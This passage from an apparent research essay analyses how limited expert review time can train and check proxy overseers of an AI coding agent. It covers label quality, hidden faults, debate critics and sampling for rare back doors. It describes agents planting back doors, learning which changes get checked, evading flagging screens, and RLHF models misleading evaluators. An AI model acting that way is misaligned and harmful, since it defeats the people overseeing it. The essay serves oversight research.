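If these thresholds applied to code review, the right choice for the five engineers would depend on how long a good label takes. If it takes an hour, they have time for 1,000, which is about the point where Mallen and Belrose stopped using quicker, less reliable labels. If it takes ten hours, they have time for only 100, and they should spend most or all of their time on the less reliable labels instead. The thresholds would probably be different for code, though, because the larger model had already learned much of what it needed for the language tasks.

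Catching rare harms also requires much higher accuracy than these models reached. Suppose a proxy correctly classifies 88% of harmful changes and 88% of harmless ones, matching the best average accuracy in the experiments. If 20 of the agent's 20,000 changes contain a back door, the proxy will catch about 18 of them but also flag about 2,400 harmless changes. Mallen and Belrose acknowledge that their benchmarks contain too many errors to study accuracy above 99%. They think good labels could matter more at that level, because such labels settle difficult cases, or could matter less, if the model already represents the task clearly.

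A hurried engineer may also make different kinds of mistakes from a small language model, and yes-or-no questions are simpler than most of what agents do. Ye and Benton's later experiments used open-ended tasks, but their expert was also an AI model.

### Several opinions on the same action

If three engineers each spend ten minutes on every change and decide by majority vote, their 1,000 hours cover 2,000 changes instead of 6,000. *Don't Label Twice* (Dorner and Hardt, 2024) proves that judging fewer changes several times is usually worse than judging more changes once when the aim is to find the more accurate of two classifiers, such as two proxies that predict whether a code change is harmful.

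Suppose that one proxy is right more often than another by a margin ε, and that each label is right with probability q, where q is more than one half. For each labelled change, count +1 if only the better proxy agrees with the label, −1 if only the worse one does, and 0 if the two proxies give the same answer. If all the errors are independent, the average count is

(2q − 1)ε.

Labels that are right 75% of the time therefore show half of the true margin. A majority vote of three is right with probability 3q² − 2q³, which is about 84% here, and shows 69% of the margin, or 1.375 times as much. Voting this way multiplies the visible margin by 1 + 2q(1 − q), which is at most 1.5. Labelling three times as many changes once each takes the same hours but reduces the random error by a factor of √3, or about 1.73, so it is the better use of the experts' time.

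This calculation explains the result only roughly. The proof uses more precise estimates of the chance of choosing the wrong classifier, and it applies to large enough budgets. For smaller budgets, Dorner and Hardt calculated the exact probabilities for more than four billion combinations of values, and one label per item was consistently best.

The result can fail if errors in the labels favour the worse proxy. Suppose one proxy has learned the engineers' habit of overlooking back doors, while a better one catches them. The hurried labels will then agree with the worse proxy on the changes that matter most. Majority votes would help if each engineer found such a back door more than half the time. But if each has a 30% chance of finding it, a majority of three will find it about 22% of the time.

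Spending longer on each change may help more than asking for several quick opinions, because an hour's review can find things that six ten-minute reviews all miss. But the engineers can produce six times as many ten-minute labels as one-hour labels, which reduces the random error by a factor of √6, or about 2.45. By the same rough calculation, if the ten-minute labels are right 60% of the time, one-hour labels have to be right about 75% of the time to be as useful for comparing two proxies. If the ten-minute labels are right 70% of the time, one-hour labels have to be right 99% of the time.

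Training a proxy differs from comparing finished classifiers because a flexible model can learn the mistakes in its labels. Dorner and Hardt limit their theorem to comparing classifiers and mention conflicting results on training. In 2008, Sheng and colleagues found that some decision-tree methods learned better from repeated labels when the labels were very unreliable. In 2021, Chen and colleagues found the opposite for language models and realistic labelling errors.

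Bertram, Fürnkranz and Müller (2022), in *Quantity vs Quality*, studied how the error rate affects the choice between labelling new examples and checking old ones again. They began with comparing poker hands, where the result of a single deal is weak evidence about which hand is stronger because it depends on cards that nobody has seen yet. They then added controlled errors to the labels of a standard collection of handwritten digits. The more errors there were, the more it helped to check old examples again. They also proposed starting with few checks per label and increasing the number as training went on. Two of the engineers could label the same few dozen changes before they plan the rest. If they often disagree, second opinions are more likely to be worth the time.

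### Whether larger models need fewer labels

Shlegeris suggests that if larger models learn more from each label, it may be best to collect far fewer labels and spend much more on each one. Mallen and Belrose tested this with MMLU, a set of multiple-choice exam questions on many subjects. Training on 256 or 1,024 good labels did not reliably draw out the knowledge in the 8-billion-parameter version of Llama-3, but it drew out most of the knowledge in the 70-billion-parameter version. OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini reached 92% accuracy with about ten examples, the fewest that OpenAI's training service accepted.

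Mallen and Belrose call this weak evidence. OpenAI may have prepared its model for such questions, and its training service may use methods that they could not apply to the Llama models. All three models date from 2024, so current models may well need fewer labels for the same questions.

Ten yes-or-no labels carry at most ten bits of information, far too little to teach a model the contents of an exam. GPT-4o-mini must have learned most of the answers before it was trained on the labels, which only got it to give them. Mallen and Belrose call this elicitation, and they expect their results to apply best where it occurs. In the coding example, a model may already have learned how an attacker exploits a careless database command. It is less likely to have learned that another department runs a nightly script that will fail if the agent renames a column. Nobody can elicit that fact if it was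 never in the training data, so the engineers have to supply it.

People can also train a model with little data by showing it examples of good answers, which is called instruction tuning. RLHF Book's *Lecture 2* says that as few as 1,000 to 10,000 high-quality samples can be enough in a given field. But each sample contains a complete answer, which gives the model much more information than a verdict on one of its own answers.

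On longer tasks, each verdict provides less information for the computing required. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models* considers tasks near the limit of what current systems can do, where an agent succeeds half the time and produces more than a million tokens, or pieces of text, per attempt. A verdict of success or failure then gives at most one bit of information. If the agent succeeds only 10% of the time, the average falls to about 0.47 bits per verdict. A larger model may need fewer verdicts on any given task, even as developers use it for longer tasks on which each verdict takes more expert time.

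### How much trusted data alignment will need

Alignment researchers also disagree about how much human data they will eventually need to train AI systems to do what people intend. The answer affects what they should work on now. If they need a lot, they will have to delegate most of the labelling, check the labellers' work and guard against anyone who deliberately plants errors. If they need only a little, experts can examine every item carefully, and developers might even consult the public about individual items.

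A small amount of expert time per action could be enough. Larger models usually learn a given task from less data, especially after extensive pre-training, and data quality may matter most in the last few rounds of training. A capable model might also do most of the assessment of its own answers. And once a model understands what people mean by doing as they intend, telling it to do so takes very little information.

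There are also reasons to expect training to need a lot of human data. Reinforcement learning from scratch can take tens or hundreds of millions of samples to learn a simple video game. For models trained from scratch, the measured relationship between size, data and performance implies that even an infinitely large model would need a certain amount of data to reach a given level of performance. Developers may also prefer human labels to labels from a model that nobody has checked as closely. A model trained with an exact description of how people will evaluate it may exploit their mistakes more easily, so there is a reason not to rely on explaining the evaluation to it.

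One researcher thinks it reasonable to aim for at most 100 times the data developers were then using to train on human feedback, but also suggests a few hundred hours of feedback as a good goal, to keep the cost of alignment low. The two targets are far apart. Projects at the time used thousands of hours of feedback, and for a project that used 3,000, 100 times as much would be 300,000 hours, or a year's work for 150 people.

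One reply to this estimate is that developers would probably accept a higher cost, perhaps more than 1% of what they spend on training, because the alternative could be catastrophic. For a training run that costs $1 billion, 1% would be $10 million, which buys 50,000 hours of an engineer's time at $200 an hour. That would fund fifty projects like the one in the example, if developers could find fifty times as many qualified engineers.

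Another objection is that no amount of data determines how a system will behave in new situations. Many policies can fit the same labels equally well, and some of them are dangerous. A coding agent that leaves no back doors in the changes the engineers label may have learned not to write them, or it may have learned to recognise which changes the engineers are likely to check.

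## What a judgement made in limited time tells the learner

Suppose the agent submits two versions of the search box, a safe one and the one that exposes the customer records. Engineers with ten minutes to compare them choose the safe version 55% of the time. A Bradley–Terry fit, which converts choice frequencies into differences in value, then gives the two versions almost equal values.

Experts can be split between two actions because the actions are about equally good, or because one is much better but they don't have enough time to find out why. *Attention Limited Reward Learning* (Xing, 2026) calls these comparisons "hard because close" and "hard because hidden". If two versions of the code differ only in their variable names, the company loses little when the agent learns the slightly worse habit. But the company can lose its customer records through a hidden security hole, and labels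 near 50–50 do almost nothing to train the agent to stop writing such holes. Training also removes the faults that engineers notice easily, so the harmful faults that remain will tend to be hidden ones.

### Attention as a multiplier

Xing models an expert's choice between two actions as

ℓ = η + βΔ.

Here ℓ is the log odds of choosing the first action, so she chooses it with probability σ(ℓ). Δ is the difference in value that she would find on considered judgement. β ≥ 0 is how strongly that difference affects her choice in the time she has. η is her default tendency to favour one option for reasons unrelated to its value, such as a liking for whichever version comes first on the screen or looks tidier.

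With β = 1 and η = 0, this is the ordinary Bradley–Terry model. Daniels-Koch and Freedman used a multiplier similar to β for judges with different specialities. In Xing's model, β can also vary between questions put to the same judge, because some differences take more effort to find than others. The idea comes from an economic theory called rational inattention, in which people weigh the benefit of a better decision against the effort of getting the information it needs. If a unit of information takes effort κ to get, the theory gives β = 1/κ, so evidence that takes twice as much effort to find has half the influence. Xing uses the theory to motivate the formula but assumes the formula itself.

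In the search box example, suppose the safe version is better by Δ = 4, but the vulnerability is so hard to spot that β = 0.05. Then ℓ = 0.2, and the engineers choose the safe version 55% of the time. If the vulnerable version also looks tidier, with η = −0.5, ℓ falls to −0.3 and they choose the safe version 43% of the time. Collecting more labels would make the developers more confident in the wrong answer.

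### When every majority is right and the ranking is wrong

In the Bradley–Terry model, the log odds for a pair are the difference between the two values r. Going round any cycle of comparisons, these differences cancel:

(r_A − r_B) + (r_B − r_C) + (r_C − r_A) = 0.

Xing also shows the converse, that if the log odds sum to zero around every cycle, some set of values reproduces them exactly, and that set is unique up to an added constant. Judgements made with equal attention to every pair pass this test, because β then multiplies all the differences by the same number. Judgements that consistently favour short code can pass too, but the fitted values will then include that preference as part of the code's quality. When attention varies from pair to pair, the sums generally aren't zero.

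Developers can still fit the model, but the result can be badly wrong. Xing's example has three actions with true values A = 2, B = 1 and C = 0. For illustration, B and C could patch the same file in nearly the same way, with an obvious mistake in C, while A could reorganise the database code and take much longer to assess. The engineers compare each pair equally often, with no default tendency.

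| Comparison | True difference | Attention β | Log odds | Engineers choose the better action | Fitted model's prediction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A with B | 1 | 0.4 | 0.4 | 60% | 47% |
| A with C | 2 | 0.2 | 0.4 | 60% | 73% |
| B with C | 1 | 2 | 2 | 88% | 75% |

The log odds around the cycle sum to 0.4 + 2 − 0.4 = 2, so no set of values fits them. When preferences are weak, the Bradley–Terry fit is close to a least-squares fit. Setting r_C = 0, it minimises

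(r_A − r_B − 0.4)² + (r_A − 0.4)² + (r_B − 2)².

Setting the derivatives to zero gives 2r_A − r_B = 0.8 and 2r_B − r_A = 1.6, so r_A is about 1.07 and r_B about 1.33. The exact fit gives 0.99 and 1.11. Both results rank B above A, although A is better and most engineers said so. B's easy win over C raises B's value much more than A's win over C raises A's, because A's win was hard to see. An agent that trains on these values will learn to write changes like B.

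The result also depends on which questions the developers ask. In the least-squares version of this example, A moves ahead of B once the engineers compare those two more than twice as often as each of the other pairs.

### Three explanations for the same votes

A more flexible model or a larger set of comparisons won't solve this problem, because comparisons alone don't determine the values. Here are three explanations for the engineers' 55% preference for one version of the search box, all with ℓ = 0.2:

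| Δ | β | η | What it would mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 1 | 0 | The versions are nearly equal, and the engineers saw the difference clearly |
| 4 | 0.05 | 0 | The version they preferred is much better, but they mostly missed the reason |
| −4 | 0.05 | 0.4 | The version they preferred is much worse, but it looks tidier |

Xing proves that for any values and any levels of attention, there are default tendencies that reproduce the observed choices exactly. Even if the developers could rule out default tendencies, any values that order each pair as the majority did would fit the data, given a suitable level of attention (β) for each pair. To choose between the explanations, the developers need an extra assumption, such as equal attention to every pair, or information from a source other than the choices.

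Low attention is expensive even when the developers know exactly how low it is. Suppose that they know β, that there is no default tendency, and that one version is better than the other by δ, but they don't know which. To identify the better one with at most a probability α of error, they need at least

n = 4(1 − 2α)² / (β²δ²)

independent labels. Halving β therefore quadruples the minimum. With δ = 4, β = 0.05 and a 5% chance of error, the minimum is 81 labels. A simple majority vote would need about 270, which at ten minutes each is 45 hours of work on one pair of code changes. With β = 0.025, it would need about 1,080. With β = 0, no number of labels is enough.

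Because β is squared, an hour-long review is worth more than the six ten-minute reviews it replaces only if it multiplies β by more than √6. For a hole that nobody finds in ten minutes but most engineers find in an hour, it multiplies β by far more than that.

### Votes between chatbots and choices between bars

Xing looked for signs of these effects in two existing data sets. One came from Chatbot Arena, a website where people see answers from two language models and vote for the better one. After leaving out ties and rarely compared pairs, he had 15,001 votes on 74 pairs of models. If each model had a single score that explained the votes, the log odds would sum to zero around every cycle, apart from random noise.

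Even the best set of scores left 4.2% of the log odds unexplained, measured by weighted squares. In 2,000 simulations that generated votes from a single score per model, noise alone left an average of 2.5% unexplained, and more than 3.5% in one simulation in twenty. The chance of noise alone leaving 4.2% or more was 0.8%. But the misfit was small. The best set of scores lost about 0.0034 bits of information per vote, and part of that was noise. Counting ties as half a win for each side also weakened the evidence of a misfit, raising the 0.8% chance to 6%.

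Uneven attention could have produced these cycles, but so could the way Xing combined the votes. Different people voted on different questions, and one model may be better at poetry while another is better at code. A single score per model therefore doesn't fit the data, but the data are only weak evidence of why.

In the other data set, 25 people made 31,854 choices between two tilted bars, picking the one closer to a target angle. The experimenters set the angles, so they knew the true difference exactly, which is rarely possible with human preferences. The slope relating a person's log odds to the true difference ranged from 0.45 to 2.70, so the same difference had up to six times as much influence on one person's choices as on another's. Xing treats this slope as β, although it reflects eyesight and effort as well as attention.

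A single choice carried 0.33 bits of information about which bar was better, but only 0.0001 bits about how much better it was. Response times carried 0.035 bits about the size of the difference. People took 2.2 seconds on average when the bars were equally good and 1.4 seconds when the difference was largest. They also tended to choose the bar they had looked at longer. Each extra second of looking was associated with an increase of 0.91 in the log odds of choosing that bar, almost as much as a one-step increase in its true quality. This resembles a default tendency, but people may also look longer at a bar because they are already inclined to choose it.

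Neither data set contains expert judgements of impact. Website visitors may vote on a chat answer after a quick read, and anyone can see the angle of a bar. Engineers reviewing code have a harder task, and their attention probably varies more from pair to pair, but these figures don't show how much more.

### Response times and beliefs as extra evidence

Xing suggests recording how long annotators take, to help tell a near tie from a large difference that they failed to resolve. Other papers, including *ResponseRank* (2025) and *Preference Learning with Response Time* (2025), propose using response times to learn from fewer labels. They rely on the drift-diffusion model from psychology, in which a person accumulates noisy evidence until there is enough to choose one option. Evidence accumulates faster when the options differ greatly in value, so a quick choice suggests a strong preference.

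*In-Context Reward Adaptation for Robust Preference Modeling* (2026) models a judgement as evidence that starts at 0, drifts at a rate equal to the difference in value between the two options, and stops at +½ or −½. The average stopping point equals the drift rate multiplied by the average time, so dividing the average stopping point by the average time gives the difference in value.

This works less well for hidden faults. If the engineer notices little of the difference, her evidence drifts at the rate βΔ, and the same division gives βΔ. An unnoticed hole then produces the same slow, evenly split choices as a near tie. Response times can reveal that an engineer is rushing, because her choices are quick as well as evenly split, but they can't reveal a hole that she looked for carefully and missed. In the experiment with the bars, response times indicated the size of the difference because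 anyone who looked could see it.

Lang and Forré (2025), in *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight*, propose interpreting an evaluator's judgement using what she believed about the action. In an early experiment they describe, people watched a simulated robot hand that was supposed to grasp a ball. Sometimes the hand was only in front of the ball, but people approved because it seemed to be holding the ball from the camera's angle. If the developers knew that an evaluator believed this, they could take her approval as evidence that holding the ball is good, and wouldn't reward the hand for only appearing to hold it.

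In Lang and Forré's model, an evaluator scores an action by multiplying the degree to which she believes each feature is present by how much she values that feature, then adding the results. Suppose an engineer values a fast search at +2 and a security hole at −8. She should give a fast but vulnerable search box −6, but if she believes it has no hole, she gives it +2. Developers who know what she believed can attribute the +2 to speed alone. But if she never believes that any change has a hole, they can't learn from her scores how bad a hole would be. Lang and Forré prove that this uncertainty disappears if her beliefs about the actions she sees vary enough to cover the combinations of features that can occur.

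Their results are theoretical, and they acknowledge that developers can't specify a person's beliefs exactly. Written assessments could supply part of the information about those beliefs, since a remark such as "fast, and I saw no injection risk" records what the engineer believed.

### People judging AI output against the clock

In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (2024), Wen, Zhong and colleagues measured how often people misjudge AI output when they have only a few minutes to check it. Thirty-five evaluators read a model's answer to a question about a long passage, along with its argument for that answer, and had three minutes to decide which of two answers was right. Ten students with Python experience had ten minutes to decide whether a program was correct, and could write and run their own tests. Both groups judged outputs that a model produced before and after reinforcement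 learning from human feedback.

The error rate on programs rose from 31.3% before training to 45.7% afterwards. On the reading questions, it rose from 40.8% to 48.2% when the reward came from a model of general preferences, and from 42.9% to 58.5% when it came from a model of human judgements on the same kind of task. Guessing would give 50%. The time limits stayed the same, so the reliability of a ten-minute judgement depends on the policy as well as on the expert and the time allowed. If the five engineers measured their own error rate on the agent's early code, that figure could understate their error rate a few months into training.

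A newer study, *From Preventive to Reactive* (2026), suggests that what reviewers look for matters as much as how long they look. It describes 14 sessions in which developers worked with an AI coding assistant. Only two developers caught security flaws that nobody had pointed out. One saw immediately that the code for updating a profile took the user's identity from the request, so anyone could change anyone else's profile. The other asked the assistant whether there were any more security concerns. The remaining twelve either didn't review the code for security or were satisfied with code that still contained flaws. Fourteen sessions are too few to estimate a rate, but extra time would have helped those twelve only if they had spent it looking for security flaws.

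Serious evaluations also commonly set short time limits. *Remote Labor Index* (2025), which measures how well AI systems do remote work, asked its evaluators to spend at most 20 minutes judging an AI system's project and at most 30 minutes comparing two. The evaluators had a human professional's version of the same project for comparison. An engineer reviewing a new code change usually has no such reference, so she also has to work out what a good version would look like.

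### Whether AI help makes each minute worth more

If an AI critique identifies which line of the search box's code to check and what an attacker could type into the box, the engineer might confirm the hole in two minutes. In Xing's terms, a good critique raises β. Doubling β gives as much information as quadrupling the number of labels. If critiques doubled β, the engineers would still collect twice as much information in total even if reading the critiques halved the number of labels they produced.

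A well-known form of such help is debate, in which two AI systems argue before a judge who knows less than they do. Researchers often compare it with consultancy, in which one AI system argues for an answer unopposed. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) tests a version of debate that resembles code review. A strong model solves a problem and argues for its solution, and a copy of that model acts as critic and agrees or disagrees. A weaker model then judges whether the solution is right. The judge can see the whole problem and the solution, so it doesn't rely on the other two models for hidden facts.

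The study used 976 programming problems and 120 visual logic puzzles from the ARC-AGI-2 benchmark, and a program can mark all of them. It measured the judge's performance with macro-F1, a score out of 100 that gives equal weight to recognising right solutions and recognising wrong ones.

| Task | Solver and critic | Judge | Change in macro-F1, debate against consultancy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Programming | Qwen3.5-122B | Qwen3.5-35B | +14.0 (+7.3 with a simpler prompt) |
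| Programming | Qwen3.5-35B | Qwen3-4B | −0.2 |
| Programming | gpt-oss-120B | gpt-oss-20B | +1.4 |
| Logic | Gemini 3.1 Pro | Gemini 3 Flash | +14.0 |
| Logic | Opus 4.6 | Opus 4.5 | +15.7 |

The two smallest changes could be due to chance. In the other three pairings, debate lowered by 7 to 10 percentage points the share of wrong solutions that the judge accepted, while the share of right solutions it rejected stayed about the same. Accepting fewer wrong solutions helps training more than rejecting fewer right ones would, because a policy rewarded for wrong solutions learns to produce more of them.

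Elasky and colleagues found that debate helped when two conditions held. The critic had to be better than the unaided judge at telling right solutions from wrong ones, and the judge had to check the critic's claims for itself. When gpt-oss-20B judged without a critic, it did its own checking in 67–82% of the correct verdicts they examined. With a critic, that fell to 16–31%, and the judge mostly summarised what the other models had written. With a critic, the judges that benefited from debate did their own checking in at least 91% of the correct verdicts examined.

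The critic's opening statement provided nearly all the benefit. A round of rebuttals made no measurable difference, and in the pairings where debate helped, the judge gave the same verdict 94–99% of the time with or without the rebuttals. A second consultant, which used extra computing but provided no independent check, didn't close the gap on the programming problems. For an engineer with ten minutes, this suggests asking for one short critique and spending the rest of the time checking it.

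All the judges in this experiment were AI models, so the results may not carry over to people. An engineer may know things about the company's software that no critic knows, and she may get tired or trust a fluent argument too readily. With only five pairings, Elasky and colleagues couldn't fully separate the two conditions from the models' general ability. They measured the labels but didn't train a policy on them.

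Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) tested debate on people in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*. The participants weren't experts in the subjects, which were scientific and technological developments such as supersonic aircraft. Each chose between two statements, read a short debate between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5, and chose again. Their accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6%. The accuracy of a separate group, who questioned a single AI consultant, went from 51.3% to 48.8%.

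The improvement within the debate group is statistically significant, but the comparison with consultancy is less certain. The percentages fit groups of 92 and 80 people, and at that size a nine-point gap in final accuracy could easily be chance. The debate group also started below 50%, so it had more room to improve, and 57.6% accuracy is still poor for a training label. A vote that weighted several people's answers by their confidence was 65.3% accurate. Discussion among the participants after the debate did not improve accuracy.

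Carro and colleagues also used AI judges. When they gave the judges no prior belief, debate raised GPT-5.2's accuracy from 84.9% to 90.4%, while Claude Sonnet 4's fell from 85.3% to 78.9%, although that fall could be chance. Debate can also mislead people. In *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases*, Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues (2026) found that a manipulative style of argument shifts people's verdicts towards whichever side uses it.

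A code critic would have to find vulnerabilities that engineers miss. In *Broken by Default* (2026), researchers proved that 89 pieces of AI-written code were vulnerable, then asked the model that wrote each piece to review it. The models identified 70 of them (79%) as vulnerable, so they could often detect faults in their own code. But a critic that called all code vulnerable would have caught all 89. How much time a code critic saves depends on how often it flags safe code, because an engineer has to investigate each false alarm.

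The critic will also miss some holes, and the engineer may feel reassured when it reports none. *AI at the Front Lines of Platform Governance* (2026) compared conventional AI help, which gives a recommendation and explains it, with evaluative help, which sets out evidence for and against the options, for people reporting illegal online content. When the AI system was right, people with conventional help decided faster and were right 86.7% of the time, against 82.0% with evaluative help. When the system was wrong, accuracy fell substantially, but overall it fell less with evaluative help. But evaluative help did not make people less likely to wrongly call for removal when the system had applied the rules too broadly.

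Help that looks best in ordinary use may therefore be worse on the cases that the AI system gets wrong. If the critic is a copy of the coding agent, it is likely to miss the holes that the agent doesn't recognise. The company could test this on old changes with known holes, by giving the engineers ten minutes each with and without the critic's comments. The test should include holes that the critic misses, since an engineer who relies on it may do worse on those than she would alone.

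## Which actions the experts should label

If the engineers have time to label only 500 of the agent's 20,000 changes, it matters which 500 they choose, because a proxy is reliable only for actions similar to the ones in its training data. If none of the 500 touches the login system, the proxy's scores for login changes are guesses based on other kinds of code.

Training adds to the problem because it changes which actions the policy takes. In Ye and Benton's approximation, each update shifts an action's probability in proportion to both its current probability and its advantage under the proxy. Suppose the first version of the agent switches off a security check in one change out of 10,000, and the proxy overrates such changes enough that each update makes them 5% more frequent. After 100 updates, they make up about one change in 76. A random sample of 500 changes from the first version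 would probably have included none of them, while a sample of the same size from the newer version would include six or seven.

### Labels on the policy's own work

Developers could save expert time by reusing labels they already have, such as old reviews of code that people wrote. Chen, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Cost-Effective Proxy Reward Model Construction with On-Policy and Active Learning*, compared existing labels with labels on the policy's own answers. They first trained their policy, the 2023 language model Llama-2 7B, on about 3,000 conversations from a public collection, then had it answer up to 16,800 new questions four times each. They used GPT in place of the expert to score a small share of the answers from 0 to 5, with reasons.

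They fitted a proxy to these assessments and used it to score the remaining answers. They then paired the best and worst answers to each question and trained the policy to make the better one more probable. With 1,700 expert labels, the proxy could usefully label about nine times as many pairs, and the policy gained about one percentage point on two of three tests. When they trained the policy on the expert's verdicts alone, it gained less than 0.1 points.

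For the comparison, the expert scored the 3,000 original conversations instead. Most of the scores were high, because people had written those answers and Chen and colleagues had picked the better ones. They had to discard all but 200 conversations to train the proxy on equal numbers of good and bad examples. A policy trained with this proxy lost 5.7 points on a set of hard reasoning questions when it answered without writing out its reasoning. With a proxy fitted to 200 of the policy's own answers, it gained 1.3 points. When it did write out its reasoning, the two proxies gave almost the same result. On the other tests, a balanced set of old labels sometimes did better than a few hundred new ones.

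On-policy labels therefore aren't always better, but code review is likely to have the same shortage of bad examples. The company's existing code base consists of changes that reviewers have already approved, so a proxy trained on it would have very few examples of what the engineers would reject.

### What a random sample can rule out

The simplest way to sample the current policy's work is to give every change the same chance of selection. If a fraction p of the changes contain a back door, the probability that n randomly chosen changes include none is

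(1 − p)ⁿ.

To find the highest rate that is still reasonably compatible with a clean sample, set this probability to 5%. Taking logarithms gives n ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. For small p, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, so

p ≈ 3/n.

If 500 labelled changes contain no back door, the developers can be 95% confident that the rate is below 0.6%. There could still be almost 120 back doors in 20,000 changes. If the engineers spent all their 1,000 hours on ten-minute labels and found nothing, the bound would fall to 0.05%, or ten back doors.

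Whether a rate of 0.05% is low enough depends on the harm. For a bug that costs $1,000 to repair, it adds at most 50 cents to the average cost of a change. For a leak that costs $10 million, it adds as much as $5,000.

The formula also gives the number of labels needed to find a rare action. The engineers would need to label about 30,000 randomly chosen actions for a 95% chance of seeing a one-in-10,000 action at least once. At ten minutes each, that would take 5,000 hours, five times as long as they have, and one example wouldn't teach the proxy much. To collect twenty examples on average, they would need 200,000 labels and more than 33,000 hours.

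This assumes that the engineers recognise every back door they see. If they recognise only 30%, the bound becomes 3/(0.3n), or 10/n. Finding none in a sample of 500 is then compatible with a rate of 2%, which would mean 400 back doors among the agent's changes.

### Labelling suspicious changes more often

The engineers will find more back doors if they concentrate on changes that look suspicious. Suppose 20 of the 20,000 changes contain a back door, and an automatic screen flags 1,000 changes, including 16 of those 20. Here is what the engineers can expect from 500 labels if they recognise every back door they are shown:

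| Changes they label | Average number of back doors found | Standard deviation of the estimated total |
|---|---|---|
| 500 at random | 0.5 | 28 |
| 250 flagged, 250 unflagged | 4.1 | 19 |
| 400 flagged, 100 unflagged | 6.4 | 28 |
| 500 flagged | 8 | no valid estimate |

With 400 flagged changes, they find about thirteen times as many back doors as with a random sample. But the labelled set now exaggerates how common back doors are, so the developers have to correct for the way they chose it. They do this by reweighting, which means counting each label in inverse proportion to its chance of selection. Each flagged label stands for 1,000/400 = 2.5 changes and each unflagged label for 19,000/100 = 190, so

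estimated total = 2.5 × (back doors found among flagged changes) + 190 × (back doors found among unflagged changes).

On average this gives 2.5 × 6.4 + 190 × 0.021 ≈ 20, which is correct. But the 100 unflagged labels have only a 2% chance of including any of the four back doors that the screen missed, so the estimate is usually about 16 and occasionally more than 200. It is no more precise than an estimate from a random sample, although the engineers have found far more back doors for the proxy to learn from. Splitting the labels evenly gives the proxy fewer back doors to learn from but produces a better estimate.

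Mistakes on unflagged changes can also greatly distort the estimate. If the engineers wrongly report a back door in 1% of harmless changes, the 100 unflagged labels will contain about one false alarm, which adds 190 to the estimate. The developers could have a second engineer check every back door reported in an unflagged change, since there will be few such reports.

If the engineers label only flagged changes, no weighting can correct for the changes they never see. The screen might catch every careless database command and miss every back door in the encryption code. The proxy would then learn nothing about encryption, and the estimate would not show the gap.

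A screen that works well at first can also get worse during training. If the proxy gives flagged changes low scores, the agent will produce fewer of them. It could do this by leaving out back doors or by writing ones that the screen doesn't flag. The developers can tell which is happening only by continuing to label some unflagged changes from each new version of the agent.

The same weights can go into the fitting of the proxy, with each squared error multiplied by the label's weight. This makes the proxy's average error on the labelled set representative of all 20,000 changes, but it gives the 100 unflagged labels 95% of the total weight. A standard formula for the effective number of labels is

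(sum of the weights)² / (sum of the squared weights),

which here gives about 111 instead of 500. If the developers mainly want the proxy to recognise back doors, they may do better to fit it without the weights and use them only to estimate how common back doors are. They would then have to correct the proxy if it predicts back doors too often.

### Producing harmful examples on purpose

Developers can also create the rare cases themselves. They could take 200 harmless changes, ask a language model to hide a back door in each, and train the proxy on both versions. An engineer still has to confirm that each back door works, but she doesn't have to search for it, so her label is much quicker and more likely to be correct. Since the two versions differ only in the back door, the proxy is less likely to learn an irrelevant pattern, such as that long changes are dangerous.

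Planted back doors may differ from the ones the agent writes itself. The model that plants them may use mostly a few well-known tricks, while the agent has stumbled on others. The proxy may also learn to recognise that model's style. To test whether the proxy can detect unfamiliar kinds of fault, the developers can fit it without one kind, such as all the faults in encryption code, and see whether it detects those. Planted faults also provide no evidence about how often the agent writes back doors, so the developers still need a random sample of its actions to estimate that.

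### Varied cases and uncertain cases

Active learning methods use a model to choose which examples people should label. Some choose examples that differ from one another as much as possible, and others choose ones where the model's predictions are uncertain.

Chen and colleagues tried the approach based on variety. They represented each text as a point in space, using numbers from inside a language model, so that similar texts lie close together. They then looked for a set S of k points that makes the following quantity as small as possible:

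the largest distance from any point to its nearest member of S.

Finding the best set is too slow for large collections, so they used a shortcut that repeatedly adds the point farthest from its nearest chosen point. Suppose there are four code changes at positions 0, 1, 2 and 10 on a line, and the engineers can label two. The best choice is 1 and 10, which leaves no change more than 1 away from a labelled one. Starting from 0, the shortcut chooses 0 and 10, which leaves the change at 2 a distance of 2 from the nearest labelled one. The largest distance from any change to its nearest labelled one is never more than twice as large with the shortcut as with the best choice.

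They tested two versions of this method, one that compared only the questions and one that compared the questions together with the answers. This is how much the policy's score on MMLU, the set of exam questions, changed when each prompt included five worked examples:

| Expert labels | Random choice | Varied questions | Varied questions and answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 400 | −0.8 | −0.9 | 0.0 |
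| 1,200 | +0.6 | +0.8 | +1.0 |
| 1,700 | +1.0 | +1.3 | +1.4 |
| 4,800 | +1.2 | +1.5 | +1.5 |

Choosing varied questions and answers was better than random choice at every budget, but usually by less than half a point, which is about how much scores typically varied between training runs. On a test of chat answers, random choice did better than either method with 1,200 labels, and the differences at the other budgets were small. More labels didn't always help. On the chat test, the gain from random choice fell from 1.4 points with 1,200 labels to 0.9 with 4,800, even though the proxy had become more accurate.

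These results favour variety only weakly, and they come from a model that is now old and an expert that was itself an AI model. They also provide little evidence about rare harm. The safe and unsafe versions of the search box may differ by a single line, so they would probably lie very close together. A method that selects for variety would tend to treat them as near duplicates and give the engineers only one to label.

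The argument for labelling uncertain cases is that an expert's verdict adds little where the proxy is already right. Jain and colleagues' fact-checking experiment offers some support, since people did better than the AI model only on the sentences where it was least confident. Ye and Benton tested this idea directly in their 2026 study. They drew about 100 samples of the policy's work and compared three ways of choosing which of the expert's assessments to use in the proxy's grading instructions:

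- **Random:** choose samples at random.
- **High variance:** have the proxy grade each sample ten times, divide the standard deviation of the grades by their mean, and choose the samples with the highest ratio.
- **High disagreement:** choose the samples with the largest gap |A_pr − A_exp| between the advantage under the proxy's scores and the advantage under the expert's.

Neither of the other rules improved on random choice, either for the original policy or after training had changed it and the proxy's instructions had been updated. Two sets of instructions based on the same samples differed more in quality than the selection rules did on average.

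The test was narrow, however. The proxy learned only from its instructions, which had room for five to ten full assessments, so the results depended heavily on chance. A proxy trained on thousands of labels could benefit more from careful selection. The published comparison also covers only the smaller of the two policies, which wrote short stories. Any story gives the expert something to assess, whereas most code changes contain no back door.

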